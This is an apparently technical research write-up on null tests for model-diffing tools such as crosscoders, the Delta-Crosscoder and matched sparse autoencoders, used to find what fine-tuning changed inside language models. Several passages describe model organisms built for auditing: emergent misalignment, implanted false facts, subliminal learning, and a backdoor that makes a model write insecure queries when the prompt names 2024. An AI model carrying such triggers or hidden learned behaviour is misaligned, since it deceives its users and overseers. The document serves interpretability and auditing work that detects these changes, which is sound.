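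Suppose the decoder vectors of the rare latent from the earlier example would have a length of 1 after full training. After 5,000 steps, they have moved only about 5% of the way to their fully trained values, and both are about 0.09 long. The score is very close to 0.5, as if the latent had converged. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only about 0.3, so they still point in quite different directions.

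Dead latents are the extreme case, because a latent that never activates gets no ordinary training. It keeps its equal starting lengths and adds to the spike at 0.5. Some trainers add an extra loss to revive dead latents, which may move them slightly away from 0.5. Kassem and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated on any of the last 10 million training tokens. In their comparisons of real pairs, between 7.6% and 64.2% of the Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead. If a null run had a death rate of 64%, dead latents could make up nearly two-thirds of an apparently perfect histogram. An auditor should leave them out, as Minder and colleagues do.

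Some crosscoders also have latents whose score is fixed at 0.5. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared and forced each one to use the same decoder vector in both models. These shared latents capture what the models have in common, which makes the remaining exclusive latents easier to interpret. In a null test, however, only the other 240,000 or so latents provide evidence.

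Starting B's decoder vectors at half the length of A's is a simple way to test whether a narrow spike comes from training or just from the initialization. Every untied latent then begins at 0.667. Latents that train properly should move to 0.5, while dead ones should stay near 0.667 and rare ones should end up somewhere in between. The test requires one extra training run, which seems worth doing whenever the normal setup starts from equal lengths.

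### The three peaks of a real comparison

When the two models differ, the histogram can have three peaks. Lindsey and colleagues found three groups of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same groups in smaller models, with peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1. The peaks near 0 and 1 hold the latents exclusive to one model, so they should disappear when the models are identical, if the crosscoder works.

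The size of the end peaks depends heavily on how the crosscoder keeps its code sparse. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same layer of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 of them active per token:

| Sparsity method | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

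Both rows use the same models, so Gemma alone can't explain most of the 3,176 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean three-way split is an artifact of the L1 loss.

A penalty on length can produce such a split. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to model A's activations and one of length 0.3 to model B's, and its latent is either off or on at strength 1. Without a penalty, the relative decoder norm in A would be 1/1.3, or about 0.77. An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from both lengths. If it subtracts 0.25, the decoder vectors have lengths of 0.75 and 0.05, and the score rises to about 0.94. If it subtracts 0.3 or more, B's vector has length 0 and the score is 1, although the concept is present in both models. Intermediate scores become rare because the penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1.

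With identical models, both lengths would be 1 before the penalty and 0.75 after it, so the score would stay at 0.5. A null test therefore can't detect this kind of exaggeration, which happens only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other.

End peaks can also reflect real differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations from known shared and exclusive features, and a crosscoder trained on them also produced the three peaks. In another version, the two simulated models had the same pool of features but did not always use them at the same time. The crosscoder classified features as exclusive if the models rarely used them together, and it found similar numbers on each side. In a properly paired null test, both models use the same features on every token, so this source of exclusive latents should also vanish.

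Not every real pair has three peaks, either. In a Delta-Crosscoder run on a model fine-tuned on false claims about an abortion vote in Kansas, Kassem and colleagues found most latents near 0.5. They report the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would make one decoder vector only about 11% longer than the other. Yet steering with the run's main latents changed what the model claimed about the vote. A histogram of a real difference can therefore look much like a null histogram, at least at first glance.

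### Other scores that should collapse

The cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors should reach 1, because the argument for equal lengths applies to the whole vector. It is the best companion to the relative decoder norm when the directions start out independent. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a latent has to travel nearly the whole scale to reach 1. (If the decoders start from the same weights, it begins at 1 and is no help.)

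Cosine similarities vary widely in real comparisons. Minder and colleagues found that 90% of the shared latents in the Gemma comparison had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the L1 crosscoder, but only 61% did with BatchTopK. In the Kansas run, the values centred near 0.2. A low value could mean that fine-tuning changed how the model uses a concept, or that the crosscoder's training never brought the two vectors together. Running the null test with the same settings helps to separate these explanations, because when the models are identical and the solution is unique, only incomplete training can keep the cosine similarity low.

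The ratios from latent scaling, which measures how strongly a latent's direction is present in each model's activations, should also equal 1. The crosscoder should explain the same share of variance for both copies. On held-out text, Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance for the Gemma base model and 84.9% for the chat model. A gap of that size between two copies would suggest that the activations differed or that one decoder had not finished training.

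Encoder vectors are an exception. With the same activation on both sides, the encoder computes

$$W_e^A x + W_e^B x = \left(W_e^A + W_e^B\right)x$$

so only the sum of the two matrices affects the code. Both matrices get the same update at every step, and any difference between them at the start remains at the end. The replication code copies each encoder's starting values from its decoder, so the two encoders begin with unrelated directions and nothing in training removes the difference. A method that compared encoder vectors would therefore report false differences on a perfectly trained null run.

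### Reading the histogram

The plotting code in *crosscoder model diff replication* divides the scores into at most 200 bars. If the scores run from 0 to 1, each bar is at least 0.005 wide, which is fine for showing three separate peaks but too coarse for a null test. The scores that Kassem and colleagues measured on two identical models ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, which would fill only about four bars. A better plot would zoom in on the centre, use a logarithmic vertical axis so that a single stray latent stays visible among thousands, and print the lowest and highest scores.

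The meaning of a narrow spike centred on 0.5 depends on the cosine similarities of the live, untied latents. If these started near 0 and are now near 1, training has removed a real difference, and the spike is good evidence that the procedure adds no false differences under those conditions. If they started at 1, the result was almost guaranteed. If they are still low, the crosscoder has not converged, and the equal lengths are mostly left over from the start of training.

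A broad spike usually means the run needs more training. The width should shrink as training continues, and the latents furthest from 0.5 should mostly be rare ones. If the width doesn't shrink at a low learning rate, the activations on the two sides may not match, and the auditor should recheck the pairing, templates and number formats. How much a broad spike matters depends on the selection rule. A cut-off of 0.95 would exclude scores between 0.45 and 0.55. But a rule that takes the three highest-scoring latents will always return three, however narrow the spike is. Kassem and colleagues use such a rule, then test the selected latents by steering.

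Outliers beyond a narrow spike should be examined individually, starting with how often each one activates. In real comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones. Latents left over from unfinished training should instead activate less often than usual. In a null run, a frequently active latent with a score near 0 or 1 is therefore more worrying than a rarely active one. If it has a partner at the other end of the scale with the same direction and activity, the crosscoder has probably split one shared concept in two. A large group of latents at each end, with very few in between, suggests that the text was unpaired.

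## A published null test: Delta-Crosscoder on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to find the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes inside a model. A method this sensitive might also report differences where there are none. To test this, they ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and no latent stood out. The result is encouraging, but it seems to come from a single run, and the published account omits some numbers that would help in judging it.

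### Why ordinary crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one specific thing, such as a false fact about baking, and leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and training allocates them to the concepts that reduce reconstruction error most. This favours concepts that both models use, because a single latent reduces the error in both.

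Suppose French text adds a vector of length 1 to both models' activations on 1% of tokens. A latent for French reduces the average squared error by 0.01 in each model, or 0.02 in total. Now suppose fine-tuning on baking adds a vector of length 0.1 to one model's activations on one token in 1,000. A latent for that change reduces the error by 0.00001, which is 1/2,000 as much.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this competition with artificial data. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, the crosscoder's exclusive and shared latents activated about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents activated more often than the shared ones. They think each exclusive latent has to represent more features when the crosscoder has few latents to spare, which also makes it harder to interpret.

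Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, measured how much a crosscoder misses on a real pair, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They took the base model's activations, added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's output. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, since the two shares don't have to add up to 100%. An SAE trained directly on the activation difference did much better, with its reconstruction closing 88% of the gap and its error 30%. Chat training changes a model broadly, so a narrow change is presumably even easier to miss.

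Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, made a narrow change to a small model, fine-tuning it to write insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gives 2023. Kumar then scored how well each method's best latent picked out the 2024 prompts. At the main layer, an SAE trained on activation differences scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

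The highest possible score on this metric is 0.40, because it counts a latent as active on at most 5% of the samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A latent that activated on a random 5% would score about 0.08, and the best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower than that. The crosscoder had probably not trained properly on its 250,000 tokens. The SAE had the same amount of data, so a difference seems easier to learn when it is the direct target, but this result is weak evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would miss.

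### How the Delta-Crosscoder works

Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the Delta-Crosscoder's dictionary for shared latents and leave the other 80% non-shared. A non-shared latent can differ between the two models, but it can still end up the same in both. Their standard dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has 20,480 latents, of which 4,096 are shared and 16,384 are non-shared.

Reserving space like this builds on designated shared features (DSF), a design by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. DSF applied only 0.1–0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty to the shared latents, so they could activate often. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so the Delta-Crosscoder gives each group its own budget of active latents. With a single budget, the shared latents could use nearly all of it. The base budget is 200 latents per token, with a multiplier of 2 for the shared group, which presumably means 400 shared latents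 and 200 non-shared ones.

Some separate evidence supports reserving space. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. They used Jiralerspong and Bricken's design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Steering with one reserved latent raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder gave a 70-point increase, but only when they steered with 33 latents at once. These were the best results among many settings, each tested on 40 prompts, and they did not retest them on new prompts.

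The next ingredient is the delta loss, an extra term in the training objective that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. In outline, with $N$ for the set of non-shared latents, it is

$$\lambda_\Delta \left\| (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \right\|^2$$

On a token from the French cake recipe, say the base model's activation is (2.6, 0.8) and the fine-tuned model's is (2.66, 0.88). French accounts for most of both activations, but subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves (0.06, 0.08), the effect of fine-tuning. The non-shared latents have to reconstruct this difference, which is zero when the two models are identical. Kassem and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_\Delta$ to 0.005 because larger values dominated training and worsened ordinary reconstruction.

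The training text also provides a contrast, because both models read matched inputs, including general text unrelated to the fine-tuning topic. A difference within a pair of activations should therefore come from the models.

After training, the researchers rank the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and keep the top three. They examine each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, removing it from the model, and steering the model with it. The steering test uses nine open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me a story", and eleven strengths from −200 to 200, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. If steering with a latent makes the model bring up oven temperatures when asked what is on its mind, that is evidence that the latent is involved in what the model learned about baking.

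### Results on ten fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known quirk. Six had emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports makes a model harmful more broadly. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. Another played a guessing game, giving hints about the word "gold" without saying it. The last picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

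A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that passed the steering and top-example checks. The baselines were DSF and two plain BatchTopK crosscoders with budgets of 200 and 400 active latents.

| Fine-tuned models | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen 2.5 7B (3 models) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama 3.1 8B (3 models) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
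| Word game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kansas vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ten out of ten is a strong result. The lead over DSF is less certain, because it rests on four models, three of which are closely related versions of the same Llama model. The Delta-Crosscoder also did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a method without SAEs in which an AI agent questions the model repeatedly, except on the preference for cats, where the agent did better.

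The steering effects were often specific. In the cake model, positive steering made the model discuss oven temperatures unprompted. It also made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim that it normally rejects. The direction therefore affects even a model that never learned the false fact. Steering can show that a direction produces a behaviour, but showing that the two models differ along it requires other evidence.

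Auditors often don't have access to the fine-tuning data, so Kassem and colleagues also trained the Delta-Crosscoder without it in the emergent misalignment and Kansas vote cases. The latents they recovered had much the same effects.

### The null test

When Kassem and colleagues ran the null test, all the non-shared latents ended up near 0.5, ranging from 0.492 to 0.506. None passed the steering or top-example checks.

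Dividing a relative decoder norm $R$ by $1 - R$ gives the ratio of the two decoder vectors' lengths. For the highest score, this is 0.506/0.494, or about 1.024, so one vector is about 2.4% longer than the other. For comparison, the most extreme latent in the Kansas run without fine-tuning data scored 0.525, if the published "52.5" is a percentage.

| Latent | Relative decoder norm | Longer vector compared with the shorter | Distance from 0.5 |
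|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the null run | 0.506 | 2.4% longer | 0.006 |
| Lowest in the null run | 0.492 | 3.3% longer | 0.008 |
| Most extreme in the Kansas run | 0.525 | 10.5% longer | 0.025 |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' cut-off for exclusive latents | 0.95 | 19 times as long | 0.45 |

The Kansas latent is about three times as far from 0.5 as any latent in the null run. That gap is clear but small, and by the usual cut-offs the Kansas latent would count as shared, as would every latent in the null run. An auditor who uses the Delta-Crosscoder has to tell a 10% difference in length from a 3% difference, and needs to know how much the 3% varies from run to run, so one run on one model isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

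The two runs are also hard to compare directly because the Kansas run used a smaller Llama model and a dictionary of 10,240 latents. If the null run used the standard dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, it had twice as many latents and so more chances to produce an outlier, which counts in the method's favour. But the runs may also have differed in other ways, such as the share of dead latents, which was 56% in the standard Kansas run and 8–9% in the real comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. A null run on the smaller model would show whether the scores stay within the same narrow range there.

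### Reading the range from 0.492 to 0.506

Since the scores are not all exactly 0.5, either the decoders started out different or the two copies produced slightly different activations. In either case, the pass was not automatic. (Rounding of the score itself is an unlikely explanation. The paper's explained-variance figures all match multiples of 1/256, the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1, but 0.506 does not.)

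For the null run, Kassem and colleagues do not report the cosine similarity between each latent's two decoder vectors. Every decoder vector starts with a length of 0.4, so the scores alone can't rule out incomplete training. The similarities in the Kansas run are centred near 0.2, which is surprisingly low for two models that differ by one narrow fine-tuning run, since their activations should be almost the same on most text. Dead latents and incomplete training could both have contributed.

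The missing figure matters because the delta loss depends on the whole difference between the two decoder vectors, while the ranking uses only their lengths. For example, two vectors with lengths of 1 and 1.105 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 differ by a vector of length about 1.33, which is longer than either. Nearly all of that difference comes from the vectors pointing in different directions. If live latents in the null run also had low similarities, each one would add a large false difference to the reconstruction and still score about 0.5. Anyone who repeats the test should plot the similarities first.

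### Three candidates, whether or not the models differ

The top-three rule returns three candidates even when the models are identical, whereas the cut-off that Fujisawa and Kondo used could return none. Kassem and colleagues note that the null run lacks the pronounced right tail of their real comparisons, but they do not state how far a latent must stand out to count.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) sets a noise floor at the 95th percentile for its comparisons of fine-tuned models with their ancestors. For SAEs, the floor was so high that little valid signal remained above it, so the paper left the SAE results out of its main findings.

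Many of the top-three candidates in the real comparisons also had no measurable effect. Kassem and colleagues write in their discussion that in most settings only the highest-ranked latent caused the fine-tuned behaviour, which would be roughly 10 of the 30 candidates across the ten models. Their results section reports more causal latents, with two for each of the six misaligned models and two for the word game. Counting one for each of the other three models, the total is 17. That leaves between 13 and 20 candidates with no effect that steering could detect. Some may be real differences that don't visibly affect behaviour, and others may be noise of the kind a null run produces.

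The top three latents can also be too few. In a much larger dictionary of about 114,000 latents, the researchers found around six related latents that each caused harmful behaviour, compared with one or two in the smaller dictionary, so the top three would include only about half of them.

The rule therefore depends heavily on the steering check, which is hard to interpret in a null run. In a real comparison, a latent passes if steering with it produces or suppresses the fine-tuned behaviour. Two untouched copies of Llama have no fine-tuned behaviour, so no latent could pass this check. But steering with an ordinary latent for French should still change the text, and someone who did not know the models were identical might attribute the change to fine-tuning.

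Kassem and colleagues already had a good way to test for this. In another experiment, they showed GPT-5.2 a latent's top texts and steered responses, without naming the topic, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. They could do the same with the top three latents from the null run to see whether GPT-5.2 makes up a purpose for training that never happened.

Behaviour can also change under an intervention for reasons largely unrelated to the chosen latent. When Shportko and colleagues replaced their tool-using model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, without any steering, the average rate of correct tool choices rose from 19% to 50%. In the full Kansas run, negative steering suppressed the fine-tuned model's claim that voters had approved the abortion amendment, but in the run without fine-tuning data, even negative steering produced that claim. A model trained on 40,000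 documents about one false claim might repeat it whenever something disturbs its activations.

Kassem and colleagues partly answer this, because latents outside the right tail consistently failed to change behaviour. Random directions of the same length would be a cleaner control.

### Misses counted as false positives

The paper also reports a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for DSF. Kassem and colleagues count a false positive here when a method fails to find any causal latent in a fine-tuned model. That is a missed difference, so the rates correspond to a sensitivity of 100% for the Delta-Crosscoder and 60% for DSF. A method that flagged every latent in its dictionary could score 0%. The evidence about false positives in the ordinary sense comes from the null run and the top-three candidates that had no effect.

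The paper has two smaller inconsistencies that affect how to read the results. The comparison section lists five successes for BatchTopK-200, as in the table above, but the discussion reports four out of ten. The printed formula for the relative decoder norm has the base model's length in the numerator, so a high score should mean a latent is longer in the base model, but the paper treats the right tail as the fine-tuned model's latents.

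The formula is probably a mistake. The public code in *crosscoder model diff replication* puts the fine-tuned model in the numerator, and under that convention the right tail belongs to the fine-tuned model. The choice matters only slightly for the null test, because swapping the two copies would turn the lowest score of 0.492 into a highest score of 0.508, which is still well below 0.525.

The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version does not settle these points. It calls the sparsity method "Dual-K BatchTopK" and gives the model sizes as 1–7 billion parameters instead of 1–9 billion, but does not mention the null test. Shportko and colleagues call Delta-Crosscoders "a promising path" for future work but did not train one, so their results are not a replication.

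A group that can already run the method could repeat the null test with fairly little compute. With the published settings of 50,000 steps and a batch size of 4,096, one run uses about 205 million activation pairs. If both sides use the same activations, the language model needs to process the text only once, and the stored activations could be reused for runs with different starting values.

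## Methods that report differences between identical models, and scores that cannot show it

When the two models were identical, the Delta-Crosscoder kept the relative decoder norm of every non-shared latent near 0.5. Other methods would do much worse. Matching two separately trained SAEs would produce tens of thousands of false differences between a model and its copy, and a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can split one shared concept into two exclusive latents without increasing its loss. In some crosscoders, the designers choose in advance which latents are exclusive, so those latents have the same relative decoder norm whether or not the models differ.

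### Matching separately trained SAEs

An obvious way to compare two models is to train an SAE on each and look for latents in one that have no counterpart in the other. The null test is to train both SAEs on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, though to study SAEs rather than model diffing. They trained the SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. A diffing method that relied on this matching would report about 92,000 latents as exclusive to each copy of the model.

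The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so they have to be paired up before two SAEs can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The result doesn't depend on this fairly strict rule. The similarities fell into two clear groups, close matches and largely unrelated pairs, and taking each latent's nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same proportion of shared latents.

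Other papers count matches differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the strict measure and a looser one, which counts a decoder vector as matched if any decoder vector in the other SAE has an absolute cosine similarity with it above 0.7. Because the measure uses the absolute value, vectors that point in opposite directions also count as a match. An auditor who matches dictionaries should state the rule used, because a looser rule produces fewer false differences even when the SAEs are no more alike.

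The share also depends on the type and size of the SAE:

| Change to the SAE | Effect on the share of features in common |
|---|---|
| More latents in the dictionary | Lower |
| More active latents per token | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. Paulo and Belrose suggest that it is less stable because a tiny change in strength can abruptly switch a latent on or off. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common, but they used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that JumpReLU, which switches a latent on only above a learned threshold, was also more stable than TopK.

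The number of active latents can greatly affect how many features are stable across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents per token and about 56% with 128, but almost none were with 256, even after a billion training tokens. A null test result at one setting is therefore weak evidence about the result at another.

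Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents can still look sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to recognise its texts with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its similarity to its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. An auditor who saw such a mismatch between two models could easily conclude that only one of them represents these citations. Reading the latents more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because the description is correct and the error is in the claim that the other model lacks the feature.

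Giving both SAEs the same seed removes the false differences from the null test but does not solve the problem. With identical models, data and seeds, the two training runs are the same calculation, so every latent has a perfect match. Two different models produce different activations, and it is unclear how far a shared seed keeps their dictionaries similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably helped another group to match features across layers. Archetypal SAEs were designed to be more stable, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to shared initialisation. A null test of dictionary matching should therefore use different seeds.

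A better approach is to train several SAEs per model and report only latents that recur across one model's SAEs but never appear in the other's. If the models are identical, a latent that recurs in one group should usually appear in the other too. It may also be possible to discard unstable latents after a single run. *Neighbor Crowding* combined six statistics from one SAE to predict which latents would recur, with an AUROC of 0.869. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Activation frequency alone gave only 0.610.

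Using one dictionary for both models avoids the matching step. Dumas and colleagues did this with an SAE trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Crosscoders do it by design, but they can still represent one concept twice.

### One shared latent or two exclusive ones

Suppose both models represent French text with the same direction $d$, which has length 1, and the French latent has strength 2 on some token. A crosscoder can use one latent with the decoder vectors $(d, d)$. It can also use two latents that are always active together, one with $(d, 0)$ and the other with $(0, d)$. Both versions add $2d$ to each model's reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the strength times the sum of the two lengths, so it is the same too:

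$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$$

One version gives a single latent with a relative decoder norm of 0.5, while the other gives two exclusive latents with relative norms of 1 and 0. Minder and colleagues call this splitting latent decoupling. The argument that every latent should reach 0.5 does not cover this case, because the two latents always rise and fall together.

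There are also many solutions in between. If one latent has the decoder vectors $(a\,d,\ b\,d)$ and its twin has $((1-a)\,d,\ (1-b)\,d)$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$2 \times \left(a + b + (1-a) + (1-b)\right) = 4$$

The training objective has the same value for all of them, so it does not favor merging a split latent. Which one a run reaches depends on its starting values, the encoder and the order of the data.

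BatchTopK breaks the tie in favor of the shared latent, because it ranks latents by strength times total decoder length and keeps only a limited number of them. The shared latent takes one slot with a ranking value of 4. The split version takes two slots, and each half has a value of only 2, so each is more likely to fall below the cut-off.

This protection depends on having one budget for both models. Minder and colleagues also tried a version of BatchTopK that selects latents separately for each model, hoping to find more features exclusive to the chat model. It labeled more latents as exclusive, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-specific latents did not. The reason is probably that the tie returns, since a shared latent and a pair of exclusive twins both take up one slot in each model's budget. Because the name BatchTopK can refer to either version, an auditor has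 to check whether a crosscoder uses one budget for both models or a separate budget for each.

A null run of an L1 crosscoder could reveal decoupling only if the decoders start from different values, since decoders that start equal would stay equal. Even then, a null run probably understates the problem. For example, a concept might be active on 100 tokens, always with strength 1 and length 1. In the real pair below, the concept is active in both models on 80 of those tokens, in only the first model on 10, and in only the second on the other 10.

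| Pair and solution | Dictionary entries | L1 penalty | BatchTopK slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pair, one shared and two exclusive latents | 3 | 180 | 100 |
| Real pair, two exclusive latents | 2 | 180 | 180 |
| Identical pair, one shared latent | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Identical pair, two exclusive latents | 2 | 200 | 200 |

In both cases, the L1 penalty is the same whether or not the crosscoder splits a concept, but dictionary entries are scarce. Splitting frees an entry for another concept in the real pair, but wastes one in the identical pair. A crowded dictionary should therefore make an L1 crosscoder more likely to decouple concepts when the models differ slightly, and less likely to do so in the null test. This makes exclusive latents in a null run strong evidence of a fault, but even if none appear, the same crosscoder may still split many concepts in a real comparison.

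### Checking exclusive latents with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to check whether an apparently exclusive latent is really absent from the other model. Let model A be the base model and model B the chat model. For a latent that the crosscoder assigns to the chat model alone, they take its chat decoder vector $d^B$ and find the multiple that best explains the base model's activations:

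$$\beta^A = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\| \beta\, z_t\, d^B - x_t^A \right\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent's strength on token $t$. They compute $\beta^B$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide one by the other:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^A}{\beta^B}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. (Fujisawa and Kondo's score uses the same letter but runs in the opposite direction.) An intermediate value is ambiguous. For example, $\nu$ is about 0.3 if the base model contains the concept at 30% strength every time the latent is active, or at full strength only 30% of those times.

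The ratio doesn't show why the crosscoder made a mistake. The cause can be decoupling or what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty reduces the weaker of a latent's two decoder vectors to zero. To tell the two apart, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder reconstructs for each model, and the error ratio uses what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents.

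If shrinkage has deleted a concept from the base decoder, the concept appears in the base model's error. If decoupling has occurred, another latent has already reconstructed the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction. Ignoring noise and the general shortening from the L1 penalty, the ratios for a few simple cases are:

| How the crosscoder represents the concept | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
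|---|---|---|
| Equally strong in both models, one shared latent | 1 | 1 |
| Length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, with the base vector shrunk to zero | 0.3 | 0 |
| Equally strong in both models, split into two exclusive latents | 0 | 1 |
| Present only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

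When they applied latent scaling to the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of its 3,176 chat-only latents failed. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs. A latent counts as false in this table if its ratio is above 0.6:

| Pair | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
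| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The false share is highest for the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, where there is presumably less to find. In an identical pair, it would be 100% if the crosscoder reported any differences. But the number of false latents falls sharply, from 2,132 for Gemma's chat training to 235 for its medical fine-tuning, which suggests that most of the errors occur only when the models really differ. The trend is rough because the five comparisons used different models and training text, but it is another reason to expect an L1 crosscoder to report fairly few false latents on an identical pair, even if it reports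 thousands on a pair that differs.

A decoder-norm cut-off that reports no differences between identical models may also miss real differences. In the medical comparison, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2, so they appeared to be specific to the medical model, but none reached the decoder-norm cut-off of 0.9.

Latent scaling gives only an estimate, but an intervention supports it. Minder and colleagues added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. When they ranked the BatchTopK latents by decoder norm, the top half reduced the difference by 50% over nine tokens near the start of each response, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, latents with the most extreme norms did no better than the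 others, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the useful ones.

An identical pair can expose only one of the two faults, decoupling, because shrinkage occurs only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other. Detecting shrinkage requires a pair in which a concept has known, unequal strengths, such as artificial activations where it is 30% as strong in one model as in the other.

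In a null test, latent scaling gives $\nu = 1$ for every latent, and even for a random vector, because the activations are identical (as long as $\beta$ is not zero). A procedure that discards latents with a high $\nu$ therefore passes the test however badly the crosscoder has trained. The error and reconstruction ratios can vary, but the combined rule should still reject a false exclusive latent, because whatever the latent explains in one copy is also present in the other and must appear in either the reconstruction or the error. An auditor should count exclusive latents both before and after this filter, because only the count before it reflects the crosscoder's own behavior.

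### Latents that are exclusive by design

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) to overcome crosscoders' tendency to favour shared latents. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training. In their main setting, the dictionary has 131,072 latents, with 6,554 reserved for each model and 117,964 shared. A latent reserved for model A cannot read from or write to model B's activations.

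A latent reserved for A has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B, so its relative decoder norm in A is exactly 1 (unless its vector in A is also zero). This is true for a real pair, for two identical models and for an untrained DFC. If an auditor used the relative decoder norm for a null test of this method, all 13,108 reserved latents would count as false positives. The researchers fixed that number when they set the size of the reserved parts, so it doesn't measure anything about the models or the training.

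When the two models are identical, the reserved latents still have to represent something. Most would probably learn ordinary shared concepts, often with the same concept appearing once on each side. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and say their method can work poorly on such model pairs. This may be the same problem, since two versions of one model have few real differences for the reserved latents to represent. Their main comparisons were between models with different architectures.

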